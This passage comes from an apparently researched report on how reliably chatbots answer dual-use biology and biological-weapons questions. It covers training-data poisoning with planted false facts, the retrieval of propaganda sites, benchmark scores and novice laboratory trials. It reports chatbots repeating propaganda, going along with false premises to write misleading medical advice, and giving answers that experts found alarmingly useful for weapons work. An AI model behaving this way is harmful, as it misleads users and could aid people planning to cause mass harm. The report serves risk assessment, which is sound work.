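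Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied false statements that can affect a model's answers without a special phrase in the prompt. They further trained eight existing models on text that included 1,000 false statements about each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained control models on the same text with the correct capitals. The misinformed models rated the false capital more likely than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons.

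The researchers then tested the models with a guessing game. They asked each model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and used a fixed rule to pick one of eight cities from the replies. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models, partly because it could correct for one wrong reply. But overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, which means many of the new mistakes were cities that the false statements had never named as the capital.

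Tian and Rizoiu's other experiment used real misinformation. Facebook posts in January 2020 claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged only 24 over fires they allegedly lit deliberately. The researchers trained a model on text that included 100 passages from these posts, 1.76% of the total. They then gave it 12 open-ended requests, such as for a summary or a public briefing, ten of which did not mention arson.

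Over three training runs, 15 of 36 answers asserted arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, and some of the others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a checker who searched for "183" would have missed the other eight. When the researchers wrote passages with the right number, 24, but kept the phrase "arrests for arson", 7 of 12 answers still made the false claim. The equivalent for Sverdlovsk would be an answer that gets the year and the death toll right but still attributes the deaths to bad meat.

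Further training on the truth did not always repair the damage. Where false capitals had replaced the true ones, the corrected models ranked the right capital first in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but in the game they led to the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Clean models given the same further training reached 88.4%. Where the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, corrected models reached 82.7% in the game. The public record on Soviet and American programmes is more like this milder case, since it contains both the false accounts and the corrections. These results come from one small model and a few training runs, so they show that the damage can persist but not how often it would.

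### Pages found by search

Retrieval is a more direct route, because a false page can affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false narratives from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. The network had published more than 3.6 million articles in the previous year, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

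Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed NewsGuard's findings in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full questions or scoring rules, had used obscure questions, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. In April 2025, they ran their own test, asking ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited the Pravda network.

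Four of their questions concerned alleged American biological weapons laboratories, so this study is the most direct evidence available. When they asked whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, none of the 32 answers cited the network. No answer to a narrower question about two dozen CIA laboratories there cited it either. When they asked the first question about Armenia instead, all eight of Copilot's answers cited the network, as did four of its eight answers to a question about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia. The other three chatbots never cited it in their answers about Armenia.

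The likely reason is that journalists and governments have spent years rebutting the Ukrainian story and have written little about the Armenian one. Alyukov and colleagues call this a data void, a topic on which reliable pages are scarce and poor ones dominate the search results. They think voids explain the citations better than any plan to influence chatbots, since the network copies pro-Kremlin material on every subject but surfaced only on obscure ones, though they admit they can't rule out deliberate targeting. The explanations also overlap, because a propagandist who publishes on everything will fill some voids by accident.

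Most of the 34 answers that cited the network did not endorse it. Four used it to support a false claim, and one named it as a source of disinformation. Another ten described "conflicting reports", which implies that a propaganda site is as credible as the sources that contradict it.

An invented disease creates a data void because no genuine research on it exists. Researchers made up a skin condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two fake preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Several popular chatbots then suggested it to people who described sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time. Three researchers in India later cited the fake preprints in a medical journal, which eventually retracted the article, Nurse.org reports in *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. If nobody had noticed,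 a chatbot could have found a peer-reviewed article to support the preprints, and the article and preprints would have looked like separate sources.

Blocking a bad site is only a partial solution. After Copilot stopped quoting pages from the Pravda network in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK, according to The Decoder.

### When sources disagree

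A chatbot with search may retrieve a document that contradicts what it learned in training. In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou gave six models, including GPT-4o, more than 1,200 questions together with documents in which they had sometimes altered the right answer. Models that had known the right answer switched to the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. They switched less often when the altered answer was wildly implausible, and more often when they had been unsure of their own answer. Plausible falsehoods should therefore be more likely than crude ones to get into a chatbot's answer. The Soviet account of Sverdlovsk was plausible partly because animals near the city really had died.

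In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein studied how language models answer disputed questions. A page's relevance to the question strongly affected which side the models took, while signs that people look for, such as scientific references or a neutral tone, had little effect. This would favour a propaganda page about the user's exact question over a long declassified report that answers it on page 40.

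Models have changed a good deal since 2024, and some recent chatbots take account of where a claim comes from. In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, based on 15 recent false narratives that Russia, China or Iran had spread (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). On average, the chatbots debunked the false narrative about three-quarters of the time. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media.

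When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had published no such story. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones, which suggests but doesn't prove that the sources contributed to the failures.

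### False premises and inventions

Half of the NPR questions were leading questions about why a false event had happened. All six chatbots passed the one about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

Models are more likely to go along with a false premise when the user asks for a piece of work. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), a study of medical misinformation, asked models to write advice telling patients to avoid a drug under its brand name and take it under its generic name, or the reverse, as if the two were different drugs. Some models complied every time, although they could match the names correctly when asked. Tian and Rizoiu cite a 2026 paper by Zixuan Chen and colleagues, which found that models that correct a false premise in isolation may leave it uncorrected in a routine task. An analyst who asks for a two-page brief on "the Soviet meat scandal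 of 1979" may therefore be more likely to get a false account than one who asks what caused the deaths.

Chatbots are most likely to invent facts when they have little information to draw on. Cossio argues mathematically that any language model must get some questions wrong, whatever its training. The proof constructs a set of correct answers that differs from the model's own, so it shows that errors must exist somewhere but gives no reason to expect one on a particular question, such as the date of a treaty. Practical measurements are more useful. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the sources cited in Google's AI summaries did not support about one in nine of the summaries' factual claims. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated.

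### Whether newer chatbots do better

Audits of different years are hard to compare. The rate at which chatbots repeated false claims doubled between August 2024 and August 2025, according to a NewsGuard report in Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Over that year, developers made chatbots refuse less and gave them web access, and both changes also made them more useful for some questions. A chatbot that declines to answer can't repeat a falsehood, so part of the increase came from chatbots answering more often. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of more than 28% in January 2026, for 11 chatbots and 10 false claims. The NPR test six months later found a failure rate of about a quarter, but it used different claims, fewer chatbots and its own scoring, which counted muddled answers as failures.

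The figures are consistent with some improvement since 2025 but do not establish it. Alyukov and colleagues also compared a few newer and older models. Grok-3 supported false claims in 10% of its answers and Grok-2 in none, but with only 28 answers from each, the difference is about three answers.

NPR compared chatbots with ordinary search, counting a search as a failure if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often than the links. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claims most of the time. Someone who reads the top of a results page instead of asking a chatbot may therefore get less reliable information.

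Most of the evidence on reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, concerns how often they make things up. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions about public figures, twice the rate of its predecessor o1. That August it reported that GPT-5 with reasoning made 65% fewer factual errors than o3. Neither result measures how well a model resists false claims in a document, and a model that reasons carefully from a false page can still reach a false conclusion.

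All the NPR and NewsGuard questions were in English. NPR describes a study in *Nature* which found that models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese, and that the pattern extends to other countries with little media freedom. Much of the record on the Korean War accusation is in Chinese, Korean and Russian, so the user's language could well affect the answer.

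### How far this carries over to biological weapons

Apart from Alyukov's four questions, these experiments concern medicine, news and general facts. Their results apply best to questions about history, accusations and treaties, where the false material is similar. A chatbot that handles fresh Russian claims correctly three-quarters of the time will probably do better on Sverdlovsk or the AIDS campaign, since historians have had decades to publish corrections. NPR reports that a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools present inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. The Armenian example suggests that new accusations against small countries have this mix of sources.

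The experiments show that false text can alter a model's answers to technical questions, but they give no basis for estimating how often it does. Much of the technical knowledge is unpublished, and specialists rarely correct errors in public, so some of these topics may remain data voids. Developers filter some text on these topics out of pretraining data and train chatbots to refuse such questions, but none of the experiments reproduced either measure.

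The effect of false material is also harder to measure for weapons questions. Alber and colleagues could ask clinicians to check answers, and Tian and Rizoiu knew which capital was correct. An answer key for weapons questions would have to stay secret, for the same reason that an error rate for the literature would.

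## How accurate are chatbots on dual-use biology when tested alone?

Because an answer key for weapons questions would have to stay secret, testers mostly ask about related dual-use laboratory work. They score the model's own answers, with no human user involved. On the best-known of these tests, several current models get about half of the text questions right under a strict scoring rule, while expert virologists get about a fifth.

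### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure the practical knowledge virologists use to troubleshoot experiments. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore measures knowledge relevant to misuse, but a high score does not show that a model could guide anyone through an attack.

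Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the July 2026 version, which has 279 questions. The company left out the 172 questions that need an image and tested 13 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on the other 107. The 13 included its own model, Beam. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model scores a point only if it selects all the correct ones and no others.

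Guessing rarely works under this rule, because a question with four statements has 16 possible selections and one with ten has 1,024. The rule also produces low scores for people who know the subject well. Suppose a virologist judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, and her mistakes are independent. Her chance of getting a seven-statement question right is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. To score 56%, she would have to judge about 92% of the statements correctly.

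Those illustrative numbers are close to the real scores. Experts scored 21.1% on the text questions, and the best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. The experts' low score does not mean they knew little, and the gap may be smaller when each statement is scored separately, but it is still real. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that the experts answered questions within their own speciality, so the gap does not come from asking them about fields they never studied.

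The ranking of the models means much less. Beam tied for third with 52%, about five questions behind GLM-5.2. With only 107 questions, a new set of the same kind could easily move any model's score by five points. Reflection AI also counted refusals as wrong answers, so the test may underestimate models that refuse often.

Closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, passed the experts earlier. Anthropic's chart shows Claude's score rising from below the experts' to well above it within a year, and The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) mentions a study in which ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists on difficult laboratory questions. These results came from earlier models and, in Anthropic's case, an earlier release of the test, so they can't be compared directly with the 2026 figures.

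### Other tests of laboratory knowledge

Models also beat the human reference scores on two related SecureBio tests that Reflection AI ran. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with organisms that biosecurity experts selected because they could be used in weapons. World-Class Biology covers advanced research problems in general, and the model must write its own answers.

| Test | What the model has to do | Human reference | Best of the 13 models |
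|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (107 text questions) | Select every correct statement | Experts scored 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (100 questions) | Select every correct statement | Median expert scored below 31% | 61% |
| World-Class Biology (96 questions) | Write an answer | PhD-level biologists averaged below 14% | 47.9% |

Written answers are harder to mark than multiple-choice ones. For World-Class Biology, three language models compared each answer with an expert's explanation and marking scheme, and the majority decided the mark. Versions of all three judges were also among the 13 models under test. The marking scheme limits the errors this could cause, but where the scheme doesn't cover a point, a judge may accept a mistake it would have made itself.

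LAB-Bench (2024) is a mostly multiple-choice test of everyday biology research tasks, such as finding papers, reading figures, looking up databases and working out why a laboratory protocol failed. Models have since come close to full marks on some parts and exceeded the human scores on others. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) therefore built *LABBench2*, a harder successor with more than 1,900 tasks.

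Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on the new test, depending on the model and the kind of task. The two tests measure similar abilities. The main difference is that the new one requires models to write their own answers and, in many tasks, find the right document or work through a whole paper to reach the right figure. Chatbot users don't give a list of options and usually don't provide a document, so the lower scores are probably a better guide to ordinary use. Web search and other tools helped a good deal with questions about the text of papers, but much less with supplementary files and specialised databases, which hold a lot of the detail missing from published papers.

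### What experts made of real conversations

Two newspapers published expert opinions in 2026 on what chatbots had actually told people. Neither gave scores.

The New York Times reported in April on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with it, and showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called some of the chatbots' proposals "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who once worked at one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought some of the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could do much with the advice, but worried about experienced people using AI.

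A scientist who asked to remain anonymous said that one long chatbot answer was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. If he is right, counting the errors in an answer is not enough to determine how dangerous it is.

The companies said that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its biologists had found the information in some of them public and harmless, and that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions. OpenAI said that one example did not "meaningfully increase" anyone's ability to do harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act. The newspaper disclosed in its article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

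The Wall Street Journal's July investigation examined questions that ordinary users had asked ChatGPT. According to *Chatboții AI știu să creeze arme biologice letale*, an account of the article by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, specialists in biology and counter-terrorism reviewed the conversations and concluded that some answers were lethally accurate. OpenAI employees had described some instructions as simple enough for a keen school biology student. OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse requests for harmful instructions, evaluates every model before release, and can detect and stop attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. Herald Business reports that the company also told the newspaper its safety measures had become "significantly stronger".

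These accounts are evidence that chatbots have sometimes given answers that specialists found alarmingly good, but they don't show how often this happens. Scientists worried about the risk chose the conversations for The New York Times. The specialists in the Journal's account are anonymous, and the newspaper learned their verdict from people familiar with the matter. Both newspapers had good reason to leave out the technical content, but without it outsiders can't check the verdicts. No one tested whether the advice would work, and a plan that seems realistic to someone with experience may still contain a mistake that would make it fail.

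The companies say that the answers were incomplete, that the information was already public, or that newer models would refuse. These replies mostly don't address accuracy. Sanderford comes closest to questioning whether the answers were right. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* leaves open whether chatbots create a new risk or just make public information easier to find. Either way, public information is not necessarily true, and that matters more than usual for biological weapons.

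### Who writes the answer key

Suppose the published papers on a harmless laboratory technique make 100 claims, 10 of which are wrong. Scientists who use the technique know this from experience but have never published corrections. One chatbot repeats all 100 claims. Another has learned the corrections from online discussions among laboratory workers and gets all 100 points right.

If a tester checks both chatbots against the papers, the one that repeats the papers scores 100 and the other scores 90. If the scientists write the answer key, the scores are reversed. Checking against the papers overstates the accuracy of the chatbot that repeats them and ranks the worse chatbot first.

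For *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, Alexe (2026), a master's student in intelligence and security studies, questioned one chatbot and compared its answers with "established scientific literature". She found the answers broadly consistent with public knowledge and accurate enough to be meaningful to a trained person with access to a laboratory, though they were not complete instructions. Her article appeared on the website of GNET, a research network on extremism and technology.

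The comparison is a reasonable test for hallucination, because an invented fact would probably not match the literature. It can't detect an imitative falsehood, which matches the literature by definition. Google's finding that the information in its conversations was public has the same limit. To check whether a chatbot's answers are true, an assessor needs a source of knowledge other than the one the chatbot's mistakes came from.

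Practising experts can supply test answers that don't depend on the literature. A virologist who has run a procedure many times may know that the printed version omits something or gets it wrong. If she writes the answer key, a model that follows the printed version is marked wrong. High scores on the Virology Capabilities Test are therefore better evidence of accuracy than agreement with papers. They suggest that faults in the literature have not stopped models from learning a lot of practical virology. Some of this knowledge may come from online discussions of biology, which Anthropic notes are included in training text along with papers and books.

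The test still doesn't show why a model got a question wrong. The model may have learned a published error, lacked the information or reasoned badly from correct facts. Experts also read the same journals, so a mistake that a whole field believes will be in the answer key as well as in the papers. The landmark findings that Amgen failed to confirm were well known before anyone repeated the experiments.

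Laurent and colleagues avoid part of the problem by planting the errors themselves, so they know the answers. For the protocol questions, experts took laboratory protocols, some of them unpublished, and changed each one in a way that would clearly make the experiment fail. The model has to identify the change. But the method assumes that the original protocol was sound. If it already contained a mistake, a model that spotted it could lose the point for a correct answer that wasn't in the key.

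The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out the most dangerous questions, which makes it safer to use, but its scores do not directly measure accuracy on them. Only an experiment can settle most technical disputes, and nobody should run one on those questions for the sake of a test. Published corrections are rarer for technical claims about weapons than for ordinary virology, so a model might do worse on weapons questions than its virology score suggests. Or it might reason its way to correct answers without those corrections, and the public evidence does not show which is true.

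### Confidence, agreement and disputes

A model that scores 52% selected the wrong answer on 48% of attempts. A user cannot tell from the score which answers were wrong, and none of these scores measures calibration. On World-Class Biology, Beam answered 37.9% of the questions correctly and refused 4.9%. The remaining 57% were wrong or incomplete, but Reflection AI does not report how many of those answers warned that the model was unsure.

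The published averages also don't show how consistently a model answers the same question. Reflection AI ran each test three times and pooled the results, so a score of 50% could come from a model that is right every time on half the questions, or from one that is right about half the time on every question.

LABBench2's protocol questions ask for a single important error because models otherwise tend to suggest several possible changes, which may reflect how they handle uncertainty. A list of five possible faults is likely to include the real one, and an experienced biologist could use it well. But the user still has to choose among the suggestions, which is the hardest part. Trials with human participants are needed to test whether people without laboratory training can do this.

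The same questions reveal that something has gone wrong, because each describes a failed result and asks for the cause. In ordinary use, a person may describe a plan that won't work and ask for help with the next step, and a reliable chatbot would point out the flaw without being asked. A model could be excellent at explaining failures and still help with a bad plan, much as the models in the drug-name study wrote misleading advice despite having the information needed to reject it.

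Open-ended conversations with experts are better suited to finding this fault. Developers pay specialists to probe models for weaknesses before release, a practice known as red-teaming. An expert can propose a flawed idea, see whether the model objects, praises it or builds on it, and judge whether the model's confidence is justified. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who did such testing for an AI company, told The New York Times that a chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask it". Sandbrink partly expected this of chatbots in 2023. But unrequested suggestions can also be wrong, and a novice who did not know to ask the question would struggle to judge the answer.

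These tests mostly leave out disputed questions by design, because a marker can't fairly score a question with two defensible answers. Laurent and colleagues told the experts who wrote their literature questions to make sure that no other source contradicted the answer, and the exact-match rule in the Virology Capabilities Test needs one agreed set of correct statements. The tests therefore don't test how a chatbot weighs conflicting papers. They also contain no questions about past weapons programmes or alleged treaty breaches, so a high score in virology is no reason to trust a chatbot's account of Sverdlovsk.

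One set of tasks in LABBench2 deals with the quality of sources. Its 150 questions come from 100 systematic reviews, which collect and sift the research on a medical question. Each question names a study that the reviewers excluded and asks why. A model that can explain this has some grasp of what makes evidence weak or irrelevant, which a chatbot reading the literature on biological weapons badly needs. However, the model is told that experts have already rejected the study, so the questions don't test the hardest part, which is recognizing a bad paper without that hint. A chatbot has to do this when it retrieves papers to answer a user.

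## Can people who need a chatbot's help tell when it is wrong?

Users also have to recognise bad information, including whatever a chatbot has taken from a bad paper. According to Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar at George Mason University who studies why biological weapons programmes fail, people who need a chatbot's help with laboratory work don't know enough to recognise bad advice, while experts would recognise it but need the help less. The Economist reported her observation in May 2026.

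Novices can check a chatbot's answer by comparing it with other sources, or by following it and seeing whether it works. Researchers ran two large experiments with novices in 2025, one in a laboratory and one on computers, and the results look contradictory at first.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI adds to laboratory biology, ran the laboratory trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked.

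Everyone had four hours of training in using a language model, followed by 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials but no instructions, and participants had to choose what they needed from a list that included irrelevant items. They could not ask another person for technical help. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

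The chatbot group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, from August, GPT-5. The developers' safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were off.

Five tasks represented the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that cannot multiply on its own.

| Task | Succeeded with chatbots and internet | Succeeded with internet only |
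|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks (cells, DNA, virus) | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Hong and colleagues committed in advance to treating the last row as their main result. Four of 77 people succeeded in the chatbot group, and five of 76 in the other. One more success in the chatbot group and one fewer in the other would have reversed the order, so the trial gives no reason to think that chatbots made people worse at the work.

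No single task showed a statistically significant difference across all 153 participants either, though growing cells came closest. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the chatbot group succeeded at it and 63% of the internet group, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. But this comparison leaves out people who dropped out, so the remaining groups may have differed in ways that random assignment no longer balances. The chatbot group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.

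Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model, which gives a range of probable values for an effect. It treats the tasks as related, so results from growing cells, where many people succeeded, inform the estimates for tasks where few did. It also accounts for differences in participants' skill.

The model's estimate is that access to chatbots multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 14 would succeed with a chatbot, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26. The estimated probability that chatbots help at all is 85.5%. For the core sequence, the estimated multiplier is 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35.

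These estimates call for caution because the researchers planned the analysis after the trial, and because it works only to the extent that the tasks resemble one another. The chatbots helped with growing cells but not with assembling DNA, which suggests that the tasks differ quite a lot.

The chatbots' advantage was clearer when Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the chatbot group reached each step except the final one in assembling DNA. Chatbots apparently helped people to start and get further, but often not to finish.

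### What the forecasters expected

Before the results came out, specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) estimated that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the chatbot group would complete the core tasks. The researchers had assumed higher rates when planning the trial, 18.8% and 40.4%.

Both sets of figures were far too high, which weakened the trial. Completion rates were so low that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if chatbots doubled the odds of success. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

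The forecasters expected chatbots to raise the completion rate by 15 percentage points, and the trial makes a gain of that size very unlikely. But in relative terms, they expected chatbots to multiply the rate by 2.25, which is just inside the range that the Bayesian model allows for the core tasks. Their largest mistake was to overestimate how many novices would finish, with or without help.

### Faster but no more accurate

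The DNA task provides the most direct evidence on whether participants noticed wrong answers. Participants had to choose the right materials, and the models frequently recommended the wrong ones. People with chatbots submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without, but their requests were correct about as often. If they had been able to keep the good recommendations and discard the bad ones, they should have been right more often.

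Hong and colleagues hypothesise that an expert can judge a chatbot's suggestions and ask precise questions, while a novice may not know enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer or to decide what to ask next. They also suggest that participants may not have used the models well. For example, 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped with troubleshooting. But people who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to test this.

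The chatbot group became more sceptical, rating the models as less helpful in the eighth week than in the second. The internet group, who had not used chatbots, became more convinced that they would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a tool.

General scepticism doesn't help a novice much, though, because someone who trusts every answer a little less still doesn't know which ones to check.

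In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and the policy-research organisation RAND of participants' conversations with the chatbots. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and concluded that more than a lack of hands-on skill had held participants back. They also reported that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

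If novices in the trial failed partly because they followed bad advice that they couldn't recognise, newer models that give better advice could help them even if novices are no better at checking it. How much is unknown, because no one has published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its study. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, according to METR, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year.

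### The red button

Some errors are much easier to notice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. During the study's design, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech as well as text. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none, which the researchers called the "red-button problem".

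The mistake about the red button confused the volunteers considerably, but anyone can see that a machine has no red button, whatever they know about biology. A wrong choice of materials looks the same as a right one until the experiment fails, and the failure doesn't show which earlier choice caused it. Participants in the Active Site trial could have DNA samples checked within a day, so they could learn that something had gone wrong, but fewer than one in five ever got the task right.

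For the main study, Romero-Severson and colleagues switched to a text version of ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model, with its "deep research" feature. This seemed to solve the red-button problem. Participants complained instead that the answers were too long and that sifting through them slowed the work.

Ten laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of work had three days to make harmless bacteria produce a human protein. Five used the chatbot and the internet, and five used the internet alone. On the first attempt, three people in the chatbot group and one in the internet group completed all three days. After second attempts, the protein was found in samples from three people in the chatbot group and two in the internet group. A difference of one person means nothing on its own, and Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot without enough participants for statistical conclusions.

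Experts also stepped in when participants were stuck, sometimes by helping them write a better prompt. This was a sensible way to find out where people have trouble, but the results are limited evidence of how novices cope with errors on their own.

### Questions on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the computer-based ("in silico") experiment, a joint study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The 57 participants did no laboratory work. They answered questions from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

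Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between chatbots and the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did longer coding and problem-solving tasks, and the researchers assigned each person to work with or without chatbots. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and were largely the same ones used in the laboratory trial.

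Accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5% without chatbots to just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a right answer are 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 4.16 gives odds of 4.16 to 19, or an accuracy of about 18%.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with chatbots and 5.1% without. Experts who could use the internet but not chatbots scored 22.2%. Novices with chatbots beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

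The one task set with no gain was a long virology problem, on which the internet group scored 58% and the chatbot group 53%. The researchers had given the human participants the key scientific paper, which they think left the chatbots less to add. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less certain than the others. But much of a chatbot's value to a novice may lie in finding the right information, which these participants already had.

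### How well they knew what they knew

Zhang and colleagues also recorded how confident participants were. Those with chatbots were better calibrated, in that they scored higher at a given level of confidence, but both groups were badly overconfident. When participants said they were 100% sure, they scored on average about 35% without a chatbot and about 45% with one.

Zhang and colleagues report that 83.1% of participants with chatbots tried to verify the output, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. These percentages are estimates, because a language model classified what participants had written.

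Checking one chatbot against another is also a weaker test than it looks. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so matching answers from three chatbots may not be independent evidence.

Despite the checking, assisted novices often did worse than the best model working alone. They scored 42% on LAB-Bench, compared with 61% for the model, and 25% on a test of molecular biology, compared with 49%.

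Checking a chatbot's answers can lower a novice's score. Suppose a chatbot gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a novice would get 5 right on her own. If she accepts every answer, she scores 60. If she rejects 30 answers at random and substitutes her own, she keeps about 42 right answers and adds one or two, for a score of about 43. If she rejected only wrong answers, she would score at least 60. A novice who scores well below the chatbot may therefore be rejecting right answers as well as wrong ones.

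Participants may also have picked a weaker model than the best one, or described the question badly. But those who deferred more to the chatbots tended to score higher, which fits the example. Deferring is reasonable on an exam where the model is known to do better than the user, but it would be a bad strategy on a subject where the model has learned a published falsehood. A novice can't easily tell which situation she is in.

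Assisted novices did beat the best model on one benchmark, a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam, by 28% to 21%. Zhang and colleagues think that working back and forth with a chatbot was particularly valuable there. But the questions were available online and a few participants found them, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that benchmark early. I would not put much weight on this exception.

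In the body of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with chatbots gave no indication of difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Elsewhere they describe these participants as having reported little difficulty, but some may never have asked a question that a safeguard would have blocked.

### Why the two results differ

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls these two preprints the most rigorous attempts yet to base estimates of the risk on experiments. The models were nearly the same, so they can't explain much of the gap, but the work people had to do was very different.

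In the computer study, experts had written the questions in technical language, and many of the questions listed the possible answers. A novice could paste a whole question into the chatbot. In the laboratory, participants first had to work out what they needed to know and then describe it, perhaps while looking at a dish of cells that seemed wrong for no obvious reason.

The comparison groups also had different chances to learn. People in the laboratory trial had up to 156 hours, and more than half of its internet group learned to grow cells without a chatbot. That left a chatbot less room to help than in an exam where the internet group scored 5%. Some participants in the computer study had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, while the laboratory participants had their four hours of training.

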